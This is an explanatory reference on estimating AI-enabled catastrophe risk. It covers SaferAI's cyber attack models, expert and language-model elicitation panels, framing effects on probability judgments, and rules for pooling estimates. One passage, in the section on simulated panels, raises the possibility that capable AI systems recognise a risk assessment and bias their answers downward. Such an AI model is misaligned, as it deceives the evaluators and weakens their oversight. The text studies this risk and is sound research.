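To test whether a review would catch mistakes, the analysts altered three of the twelve probabilities in one model, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent it to a reviewer. He questioned all three. He suggested 60% for a step they had raised from 50% to 85%, and said another, raised from 70% to 90%, was a little high. He thought the third step, which they had cut from 90% to 25%, was unlikely to be much of an obstacle. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false. The published log also covers only the altered values, so readers can't tell how often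 he objected to the nine genuine ones.

The fourth step is to choose test results that can indicate how much AI would help attackers. The analysts picked two of more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks because AI had not yet mastered them and their tasks could be ranked by difficulty. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The analysts matched each parameter to the more relevant benchmark, but the match is sometimes poor. For instance, email fraud relies on deceiving people, and neither benchmark directly tests how well AI does this.

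### What the experts answer

The fifth step is expert elicitation. Experts estimate each parameter on the assumption that the attacker has full access to an AI system and that a certain benchmark task is the hardest that system can solve. "Hardest" means that the system solves this task and easier ones more than 90% of the time but mostly fails at harder ones. Experts also consider what else such a system could probably do. They repeat the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which shows how the parameter changes as AI improves. When a company releases a new system, an analyst can use its benchmark results to find the parameter's value without consulting the experts again.

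Experts can also answer conditional questions about a whole catastrophe. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3%, and 1.5% assuming AI had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. These experts estimated the total risk intuitively, whereas SaferAI's experts estimate only the parts of a risk model.

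SaferAI's panels follow the IDEA protocol. Each expert first studies the model and its evidence alone, answers every question and writes down their reasons. The group then meets to discuss the answers, and superforecasters press the members on their biggest disagreements. Afterward, the experts revise their answers in private, and the analysts aggregate the revised answers.

For each question, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the two limits. For one step of an attack, an expert might give a range of 20% to 60%, a best guess of 40%, and 80% confidence in the range. People tend to be overconfident when someone else fixes the confidence level and they only supply the range, so the protocol lets experts choose their own level.

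This process can take up to a month of part-time work for a single model. One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. It has ten parameters, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so each expert faced 50 of these four-part questions in two rounds and had to give reasons. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed. They completed only the ransomware model, and language models supplied the estimates of AI's effect in the other eight.

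The human panel's answers were uneven. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, although an expert far from the group has reason to give a wide range. One expert put a parameter at a third of its baseline value, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability. The experts also disagreed much more over counts and dollar amounts than over probabilities, which have less room to vary.

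### From answers to a distribution

The sixth step turns the answers into a distribution of annual losses. For each probability, software fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve that runs between 0% and 100%. For the answer above, the curve would peak at 40% and have about 80% of its area between 20% and 60%. The software uses these curves instead of just multiplying the best guesses because a best guess is the value an expert thinks most likely, which can be far from the average of all the values they consider possible.

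Counts and dollar amounts have no natural upper limit. For these the software fits a PERT distribution, a stretched form of the beta with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose the fitted curve for the number of attackers runs from 20 to 200 and peaks at the expert's best guess of 50. The mean is (20 + 4 × 50 + 200) / 6, or 70. Using 70 attackers instead of 50 raises the baseline loss in the example from $24 million to $33.6 million. The ranges experts give can therefore matter as much as their best guesses.

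The software then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions and calculates the annual loss. Every expert has the same chance of being picked, so the experts are weighted equally. Because each run uses only one expert's answers, it keeps the connection between those answers, which Froolow's main simulation lost. The final distribution shows how uncertain the experts are about the average annual loss, not how much losses would vary from year to year.

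### What the model leaves out

Within one expert's answers, the software still draws the parameters independently, apart from their shared link to the benchmark scores. But more people will presumably attempt an attack if it often works. Suppose there is an even chance of 25 attackers who succeed 3% of the time or 75 who succeed 9% of the time. The averages are still 50 attackers and a 6% success rate, but the expected loss is $30 million instead of $24 million.

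A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's plain-language account of the method, raised this problem and added that defenders will spend more on security as their losses grow. SaferAI agreed that such feedback loops matter. Statistical tools called copulas could link the parameters, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link, and SaferAI was unsure whether poor estimates would be better than none.

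The model also leaves out routes that nobody thought of. Modellers often add a "leak" term for these, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. In the example of two routes with a combined chance of 44%, a 10% chance of getting through by an unlisted route would raise the total to about 50%.

The models also include little detail about extreme damage. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average damage per attack, which is hard to judge if a few rare attacks account for much of the total. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 do $1 million of damage and the other does $1 billion. The average is about $2 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $1 million and miss half the expected loss. Murray and colleagues think their totals are probably too low wherever damage is distributed like this. They recommend modelling extreme cases separately, and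 those cases are the main concern for anyone interested in catastrophe.

Other omissions push the estimates up. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system, as if its safeguards had failed, and that defenders don't respond with new protections. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues suggested treating such models as lower bounds, since a handful of scenarios covers only part of the risk. That is fair for the total across all kinds of attack, but the estimate for a single scenario could be too high or too low.

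### Results for nine kinds of attack

In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues compared three situations: no useful AI, the best AI available in October 2025, and a hypothetical AI able to do the hardest tasks they had selected from both benchmarks. The October 2025 AI increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for email fraud by amateurs. The hypothetical AI raised the estimates further. AI has advanced a good deal since October 2025, so the second situation is out of date.

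Estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. They fell partly because the simulated experts expected the AI of the time to mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The rest of the drop seems to be an artefact of the simulated experts often giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the earlier example, if the curve for the number of attackers still peaked at 50 but ran only from 40 to 60, its mean would drop from 70 to 50. The estimated loss would then fall by 29%, even though the most likely number of attackers had not changed.

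No single parameter explained most of the change in all nine scenarios. To calculate each parameter's share, Murray and colleagues compared the logarithms of the increases, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In the tabulated example, AI nearly doubles the chance of success. If it also doubled the number of attackers, each change would account for about half of the total increase. AI's largest effect was on the number of attackers in some models and on the chance of success or the damage in others, but never on the number of attempts per attacker.

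Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They think the models are more useful for comparing risks and for showing experts exactly where they disagree.

### Panels of simulated experts

For eight of the nine scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated AI's effect by playing five invented experts, one of them a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them. For each question, it analysed what skills the benchmark task requires, set a plausible range, weighed the arguments, checked its answer against the baseline and gave a final estimate. Its instructions included a warning that it had been overconfident in the past. SaferAI used a single round of estimates because a second had not noticeably improved them in early trials. A human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

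A human panel and a panel simulated by language models both answered the questions about ransomware attacks on small businesses. The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but some of its counts and dollar amounts were as much as 70% lower. The model multiplies these quantities, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. In some cases, the human panel predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated panel did. If the simulated panel's estimates were similarly low in the other eight scenarios, a human panel would have produced much higher totals there too.

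Human panels also disagree with one another. In a pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked two panels of experts about a single step of an attack. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, found that the two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. They then put the same questions to simulated panels. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the human panel with the higher estimates by 5 points, and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel differed from it by 12.8.

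Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. (Fritz co-wrote SaferAI's cyber paper, so this test was not entirely independent.) They hid one AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed a panel how other systems had done, and asked it to estimate the missing figure. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true values was 0.91 to 0.98 for the same two models. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. Most of the accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the panels were relying on what they knew about the systems.

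These results are good, but the questions were fairly easy because most of the hidden figures fell within the range of the figures the panels were shown. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden system had done better than every system the panel could see. Forecasting future AI is more like this harder case. The panels also judged their own uncertainty poorly. The ranges they called plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

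A third comparison used a 2019 study in which 22 scientists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the simulated panels' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two simulated panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

Simulated panels do have the advantage that researchers can inspect their reasoning and rerun them cheaply. On SaferAI's ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz noticed that their panels estimated much smaller ransom payments than people did. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, although the question was only about the size of the payment. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's median was within 6% of the human median. But they looked for the mistake because they had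 human answers to compare, and researchers who replaced people entirely with simulated experts would have no such comparison to prompt a search.

Five personas are also not equivalent to five experts. In the same study, when one language model played different personas, their first-round answers differed by 2.4 points on average, and discussion reduced this to 0.5. When different language models played the same persona, their answers differed by 4.8 points, and by 4.4 after discussion. Using several language models would therefore add more variety than inventing more personas.

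Using language models to estimate AI risk is also somewhat circular. Models that underrate AI capabilities will give low estimates of the risk, and several models trained on similar text may agree only because they share this error. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable systems might recognise when they are part of a risk assessment and bias their answers. SaferAI's simulated experts did give low figures, arguing plausibly that skill at security puzzles may not carry over to real attacks, but a system that was biasing its answers downward could give the same reason. Human review helps only if the reviewers can judge the answers independently, and nobody has a record of outcomes to check the totals against.

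### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

SaferAI builds each of its models as a Bayesian network but uses it mainly to calculate losses from benchmark scores. The model can't calculate, for example, the probability that one step succeeds given that another has. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks more fully, to decide when a cyber risk has become intolerable.

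Most of the cyber risk thresholds that AI companies have published describe abilities in words, such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker, which two assessors could easily interpret differently. Jackson and colleagues want measurable thresholds that take account of new evidence. In an invented example, analysts see a 20% chance that a new AI system would greatly help fraudsters. They put the chance of losses exceeding an agreed limit at 50% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of exceeding the limit is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%.

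Evaluators then run a test that 80% of the dangerous systems would pass, but only 10% of the others, and the new system passes. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it would greatly help fraudsters rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises to 35%. If the rule is to delay release whenever this second chance is above 25%, the company must wait. If it then adds safeguards that cut the 50% to 20%, the chance of exceeding the limit falls to 15%, and the release can go ahead.

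A network like this can therefore include the defences that SaferAI's models leave out. Jackson and colleagues used phishing to show how an analyst could turn what is known about AI's effect on fraudulent messages into measurable variables, but they did not propose a definitive threshold. In a later workshop report, they treat the two methods as suited to different questions and expect analysts to need several models.

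A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. It can also require many probabilities. An outcome that depends on three yes-or-no factors needs eight, one for each combination of factors, and an outcome that depends on ten needs 1,024. Where data are missing, experts have to supply these probabilities, and SaferAI could recruit only nine experts for a model with ten parameters.

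## Why does an expert's direct estimate differ from the model's, and how are the two kept separate?

An analyst can also ask the experts who supply a model's inputs how likely the catastrophe is overall. Their answers don't always match the model's result. For example, Kokotajlo's six probabilities for Carlsmith's premises multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Such a gap may mean that the model omits something, that something distorted the direct judgment, or both.

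### Errors on the model's side

Carlsmith regarded the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound because a takeover could happen even if one of the premises were false. A direct estimate includes such cases, which may partly explain why Kokotajlo's was 21 points higher than his product.

The whole argument behind a model can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of disaster holds only if the theory, the model and the arithmetic are all sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

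P(X) = P(A) × P(X given A) + P(not A) × P(X given not A)

Suppose a model gives a 0.1% chance of disaster, but there is a 10% chance that it is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is then 0.09% plus 0.5%, or about 0.6%, most of which comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the model had given 5%, the same chance of a flaw would have left the total at 5%.

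A more specific objection to long chains of steps, the multiple-stage fallacy, was part of Soares's case against Carlsmith's six premises. In the standard example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, criticised this reasoning in *The multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%, or about 86% for each stage.

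Yudkowsky's main objection was that the probability for each stage must assume success at all the earlier ones. A candidate who has won several rounds is probably stronger than he first seemed, so a forecaster who ignores those wins will set the later probabilities too low. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the idea, adds that a low estimate at the outset might still have been reasonable. The likelier mistake was to give Trump only even odds at each of the last two stages, even if he had passed the first four.

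Carlsmith warned of the same difficulty with his own premises. An expert judging how likely humanity is to lose power, assuming a trillion dollars of damage has occurred, may instead answer for the world they expect, in which defenders are competent and the damage never happens.

Estimates for long chains can also come out too low because people tend to find moderate probabilities reasonable, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* notes. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance, given the ones before, the whole chain has a 60% chance. A forecaster who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and writes 80% for each step will get 11%. The same habit inflates the total for alternative routes to disaster. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give a total of 18%, but a forecaster who puts each at 5% will get 40%.

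However, multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, and some events do require a long series of unlikely things to happen. In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), Tim van Gelder connects Yudkowsky's argument with people's alleged failure, in everyday judgment, to multiply probabilities along a chain of independent events. To someone who makes that error, a long chain will feel more probable than it is, and the model's low estimate will be the better one.

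The number of steps therefore can't show which estimate to trust. It is more useful to check whether every step is necessary, whether the expert estimated each step assuming the earlier ones held, and whether the expert was willing to write 98% where the evidence called for it. Another check is to merge some steps and estimate again. When Carlsmith did this, his total barely changed.

### Narrow questions or one broad one

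An expert's direct estimate can reflect factors missing from the model. Murray and colleagues give the example of a state's hackers trying to get into a network. An expert may have a fair idea of how often such attempts succeed without being able to list every way in. If the modeller splits the question into particular methods of entry, the model will omit some that the expert's overall estimate covered. Experts may also picture different mechanisms when they answer the narrower questions, so their combined answers can describe an incoherent attack. Asking about the broad outcome avoids this problem because all the experts estimate the same thing, whatever mechanism they picture.

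Murray and colleagues think that an expert answering a broad question has to weigh many factors at once, which makes the answer less accurate. The answer also doesn't show which step defenders should work on. They therefore keep splitting the attack into smaller steps until an expert can estimate each one and the steps capture every way that AI might help. They avoid steps that would make the attack branch, and steps that can fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers. They also stop when choosing sub-steps would add more error than it removes, which typically happens when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers carry it out.

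The commenter who raised the problem of feedback loops in SaferAI's models doubted that splitting the estimate into so many steps helps at all. The commenter thought cybersecurity experts who knew what a new AI system could do would predict its annual damage better than a model built from their answers about single steps. The experts could allow for those loops, or for a government stepping in once the damage became serious. Omitting one factor that large could reduce accuracy more than precise estimates of the rest would improve it.

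SaferAI replied that the experts at its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and to agree on. It also cited a textbook that argues, based on studies from 1988 to 1996, that detailed questions produce better estimates. It accepted that the studies are old and might not apply to its kind of model, and it was unsure whether the improvement in each answer would remain after the model combined the answers.

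The commenter thought easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, the commenter argued, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a structure chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that experts may disagree about the total because they are picturing different scenarios, which narrow questions help to prevent. Both explanations are plausible, and asking the same experts both narrow and broad questions would help to tell them apart. SaferAI wants to do this but had not had the time or money. It would use the broad answers partly to calibrate the detailed model. This is a sensible way to find faults in the model, but once an analyst has tuned it to match the experts' direct estimates, it is no longer an independent check on them.

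### What distorts a direct judgment

Direct estimates also reflect influences that have little to do with evidence. A catastrophe that someone can picture vividly may feel more likely, although each added detail makes that exact story less probable. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, says that people mostly treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about the possibility. Any survey about human extinction asks people to think about such a possibility, so it may lead them to give it too much weight.

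Social pressure might lead a researcher to lower an estimate to avoid sounding alarmist, or to raise it to match worried colleagues. People who think the risk is high are also more likely to study it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The experts' estimates may still be right, but they are less independent than the number of experts suggests.

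The effects of a question's wording are easier to measure. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people can give the same event different probabilities when it is described differently. On their account, listing an event's sub-cases, or "unpacking" it, makes it seem more likely, and unpacking the alternatives makes it seem less likely.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on doctors. They had 59 doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" on the short list covered the same possibilities as the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long one. Doctors with the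 short list gave it an average of 50%, while the average probabilities for the matching entries on the long list added up to 69%. Naming the extra diagnoses also roughly halved the average probability of gastroenteritis, from 31% to 16%.

In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes:

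| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Redelmeier and colleagues found that average probability estimates for a set of outcomes added up to 164%, even though exactly one of the outcomes had to happen. When medical students judged either a patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay or the same patient's chance of dying in hospital, the two averages added up to 99%. The researchers concluded that people overrate whatever the question spells out compared with what it leaves unsaid. An analyst who asks different experts about different causes of AI catastrophe and adds up the answers could get a total that is too high for the same reason.

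More detail does not always raise the total, though. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical examples of a category did not change its judged probability, while listing unusual ones lowered it. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found across six studies that detail can often make an event seem less likely, especially if people would have thought of the details anyway. They think the detail makes the event feel more complicated, which people take as a sign that it is unlikely.

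An experiment by Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, comes closer to what happens when an expert reads a risk model. They told 200 people that everyone has a 58% chance of getting an infection from a flea bite. For one group, a single kind of flea accounted for the whole 58%. The other group saw seven kinds, each with a small share, such as 8% or 10%. On average, the second group rated the total likelihood lower on a slider. Most of that group still answered close to 58%, but a minority answered far lower, some because they averaged the seven shares instead of adding them. Participants who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answers showed no effect.

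An expert who reads the model first might therefore raise their direct estimate, because reading it reminds them of routes they had overlooked, or lower it, because they have just seen many small probabilities. The reminder could well improve the estimate, and Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking as a possible remedy for overconfidence. But once the expert has seen the model, nobody can tell how much it influenced their estimate.

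### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest effect of wording on estimates of AI risk appeared in a survey of the public that the XPT team ran alongside the tournament. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes it in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Several hundred people recruited online first answered in percentages. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

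The team then gave the same people eight or ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for new answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

This test changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also can't show which answer was closer to the truth. In a follow-up, the team removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest probability left on the list. They may have had no figure in mind, only a feeling that the risk was as small as possible.

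Percentages can mislead too, because someone who thinks in whole percentages has little room between "impossible" and 1%. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and settled on about 15%.

Reference points can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, closer to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000. A single guess is weak evidence, but questions like this one have known answers, so researchers can use them to test which format produces the most accurate estimates. Karger and his collaborators had started a large experiment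 of this kind, and early results suggested that some formats work better than others.

When Karger gave the interview, the team had not tried the "1 in X" test on experts or superforecasters. People who already have a considered view probably move less than the public did, but even if the 600,000-fold effect were a thousand times smaller, it would still be larger than most disagreements about AI risk. The form of a question certainly affects experts too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers about future milestones in two ways, either for the year by which an event would have a given probability or for its probability by a given year. Both versions ask about points on the same curve, but the respondents did not treat them as equivalent, and it isn't clear which gives better forecasts.

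*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may also misread the "1 in X" form, taking a 1 in 700 chance to be greater than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the bigger number. It suggests giving a statistic in more than one format. An analyst could adapt this by having an expert write an estimate as both "6%" and "60 in 1,000" and check that they mean both.

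### How two estimates turn into one

Comparing a model's estimate with an expert's direct estimate is informative only if the two could have differed. The most obvious threat to this is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards numbers they have recently seen. An expert who has just calculated 1.2% with the model will tend to give a direct estimate close to 1.2%. If the direct estimate comes first, it can anchor the expert's inputs to the model instead. An analyst can limit anchoring by leaving some days between the two tasks and by not showing a running total while the expert fills in the model. Having different people supply the inputs is better still.

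An expert can also adjust the inputs until the output feels right, perhaps without noticing. Someone who felt that Carlsmith's 5.1% should be nearer 10% could raise the six probabilities behind it to 75%, 90%, 45%, 75%, 45% and 98%. The product would then be 10%, even though no input has moved by more than ten percentage points and each new value is easy to defend.

The reviews of Carlsmith's report show how hard it is for a reader to know whether this has happened. Eleven of the twelve reviewers gave enough figures to compare the product of their answers with their overall estimate. For all of them except Kokotajlo, the two match to within about a percentage point. Most of those ten probably just multiplied their answers, although some may have adjusted the answers to fit an overall view. Either way, their overall figures can't be used to check the model.

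If an expert adjusts a model's inputs to bring its output closer to their direct estimate, averaging the two estimates counts the same intuition twice. Suppose the expert's direct estimate is 10%, and the model would give 2% if they chose the inputs without thinking about the total. The average is 6%. If the expert instead adjusts the inputs until the model gives 8%, the average rises to 9%. This is equivalent to giving the direct estimate seven eighths of the weight and the original 2% one eighth, instead of half each.

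When one person makes both estimates, even strict separation can't make them fully independent, because a mistaken belief, for example about how hard alignment is, will affect both.

### Independent impressions

An expert's estimate may also reflect other people's estimates. A person's independent impression is the probability they would give based only on the evidence and arguments they have weighed themselves. Their all-things-considered view also takes account of what others have concluded. An expert whose own reasoning points to 20% might settle on 10% after learning that several colleagues she respects say 5%. The 10% figure is probably better for her own decisions, since her colleagues may know something she doesn't.

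For a panel, though, the independent impressions are more useful. Suppose five experts have independent impressions of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%, which average 13.6%. A famous researcher then announces an estimate of 30%, and each expert moves halfway towards it. This raises the average to 21.8% and halves the range, so the panel seems to agree more than it did. The researcher's estimate now has half the weight in the panel's average, even though the researcher isn't a member. An analyst who wants to include the researcher can do so openly, as a sixth member.

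An expert can learn from a colleague's argument and still have an independent impression. If a colleague points out a way for an AI system to evade a safeguard, an expert who checks the idea and changes their estimate is still relying on their own assessment. Adopting part of the colleague's number without knowing the reasons for it is deference. The two are hard to separate in practice, and an expert who has read a famous estimate can't forget it at will. The best they can do is give the figure they think their own reasons support and note which estimates they already knew. The IDEA protocol partly protects independent impressions by having experts answer alone before they meet.

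### A procedure for recording both estimates

An analyst can guard against most of these problems by writing things down in a fixed order. The table shows such a record for an invented expert, using the three-step model from the beginning of this reference, which gave 1.2%.

| Step | Entry | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the event and the combining rule | By the end of 2050, an AI system that has escaped human control kills at least a million people. Rule: plain average | Surveys in which wording changed the answers; argument for fixing the rule early |
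| Write the direct estimate before seeing the model | 6%, or 60 in 1,000. Independent impression. Already knew of a survey median of 5% | Experiments on unpacking and small probabilities |
| Estimate the inputs, each assuming the earlier steps | AI has the ability: 60%. A system escapes: 20%. People fail to stop it: 10% | Rules of probability for the conditions; some older studies for the splitting |
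| Compute | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.2% | Arithmetic |
| Log the gap and explain it | Gap of 4.8 points. The model allows only one escape. The direct estimate wrongly included deliberate misuse. Corrected figures: model 3.25%, direct 4% | Argument |
| Combine | (3.25% + 4%) / 2 = about 3.6% | Depends on the rule |

In this example, the expert realised that if AI systems escape at all, there will probably be about three escapes, each with a separate 10% chance that people fail to stop it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, which raises the model's result to 3.25%. She also noticed that two percentage points of her 6% estimate came from people deliberately using AI to kill, which the definition excludes. Removing them lowers her estimate to 4%, still 0.75 points above the model's result. She should record that difference as unexplained instead of looking for an input to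 change.

The fifth step could easily allow tuning again, so it needs its own rules. The original figures stay in the record beside the corrected ones. A correction needs a reason that would make sense to someone who had not seen the gap, such as a missing route or a misread definition; "1.2% seems too low" doesn't qualify. The expert should also look for mistakes whose correction would widen the gap. Someone who searches only for missing routes whenever the model's estimate is low will find some, and the estimate will always move towards the intuition.

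The experiments on doctors and flea bites give good reason to write the direct estimate first, since a list of sub-cases can move people's judgments in either direction. But nobody in them was estimating AI risk, and the flea experiment also suggests that such a list may hardly affect people who keep the total in mind. The XPT team's test is a strong reason to record the answer format and any examples the expert saw, but it doesn't show which format to choose.

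Splitting the event into steps has been tested more thoroughly, on questions with known answers, than recording independent impressions, logging the gap or fixing the combining rule in advance. Those three practices rest on a good argument, which is that each makes it harder to count an opinion twice without anyone noticing. SaferAI plans to put narrow and broad questions to the same experts, and could test the practices at the same time, for example by having half the experts write their direct estimates before they see the model and the other half afterwards.

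## What rules turn the two estimates into one?

The last entry in that record depends on which rule the expert chose at the start, and the common rules can give quite different results. Suppose an expert's model gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, about what Carlsmith's six premises give, and her intuitive estimate is 30%. She has corrected the mistakes she could find and can't explain the rest of the gap.

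### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. If *M* is the model-derived estimate, *J* is the intuitive one and *w* is the weight on the model, between 0 and 1, then

combined estimate = *w* × *M* + (1 − *w*) × *J*

With equal weights, this gives 17.5%. Logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds instead:

log-odds of combined estimate = *w* × (log-odds of *M*) + (1 − *w*) × (log-odds of *J*)

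The log-odds are about −2.94 for 5% and −0.85 for 30%. Their average is −1.90, which converts to a probability of 13.1%. Multiplying the two odds, 1/19 and 3/7, and taking the square root gives the same answer.

| Weights, model to intuition | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| 1 to 1 | 17.5% | 13.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 23.8% | 20.2% |

When both estimates are below 50%, logarithmic pooling always gives the lower result. In this example, though, the weights matter more than the choice of rule.

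Linear pooling is suitable when exactly one of the estimates is right. Suppose a coin toss has settled whether the true chance of catastrophe is 5% or 30%, but nobody has seen the result. The right figure for a decision is then the mean, 17.5%, as in the earlier two-step example. The standard objection is that an expert seldom believes that exactly one of her two estimates is right. She probably thinks both are somewhat wrong, and that a better analysis might give 12% or 40%. The weights then no longer represent the chance that each estimate is right, and it is unclear what they do represent.

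Logarithmic pooling makes more sense when the two estimates are imperfect readings of the same evidence. By Bayes' theorem, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, which adds a term to the log-odds. Averaging the log-odds therefore averages the evidence behind the two estimates, an interpretation set out in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021).

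Critics of this rule usually object that one extreme value can dominate. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), estimates of 0.1% and 50% pool to about 3%, whereas linear pooling would give 25%. If one source gives exactly zero, the result is zero whatever the other gives. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this sensitivity as a virtue because it gives serious weight to low probabilities. If the expert's model had given 0.5% instead of 5%, the linear pool would have fallen only from 17.5% to 15.3%, but the logarithmic pool would have fallen from 13.1% to 4.4%. The larger fall is right if the model's low figure reflects strong evidence of safety, but wrong if the modeller forgot a route to disaster.

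### Two consistency tests

A good rule should give the same answer whether the expert combines her estimates before or after learning something new. Linear pooling does not. Suppose a safety test gives a result that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Updating each estimate first raises 5% to 20.8% and 30% to 68.2%, which average 44.5%. Pooling first gives 17.5%, which the test result then raises to 51.5%. Logarithmic pooling gives 42.9% in either order. This independence from order is called external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that without it, someone who controls when the information arrives can influence the result.

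Logarithmic pooling fails a different test, because its result can change when an event is split into parts. Suppose the model's 5% consists of 1% for deliberate misuse and 4% for accidents, and the expert's 30% consists of 20% and 10%. Pooling the two causes separately gives 4.8% for misuse and 6.4% for accidents, which add up to 11.2%, whereas pooling the totals gives 13.1%. Linear pooling gives 17.5% either way.

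*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) states that no pooling formula passes both tests. Ignoring one of the estimates would pass, but that doesn't combine them. Some statisticians reply that the tests are irrelevant, because a pooled probability is not any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. This is a fair defence of a committee's average, but it is weaker when an expert merges her own two estimates, because she presumably intends to believe the result.

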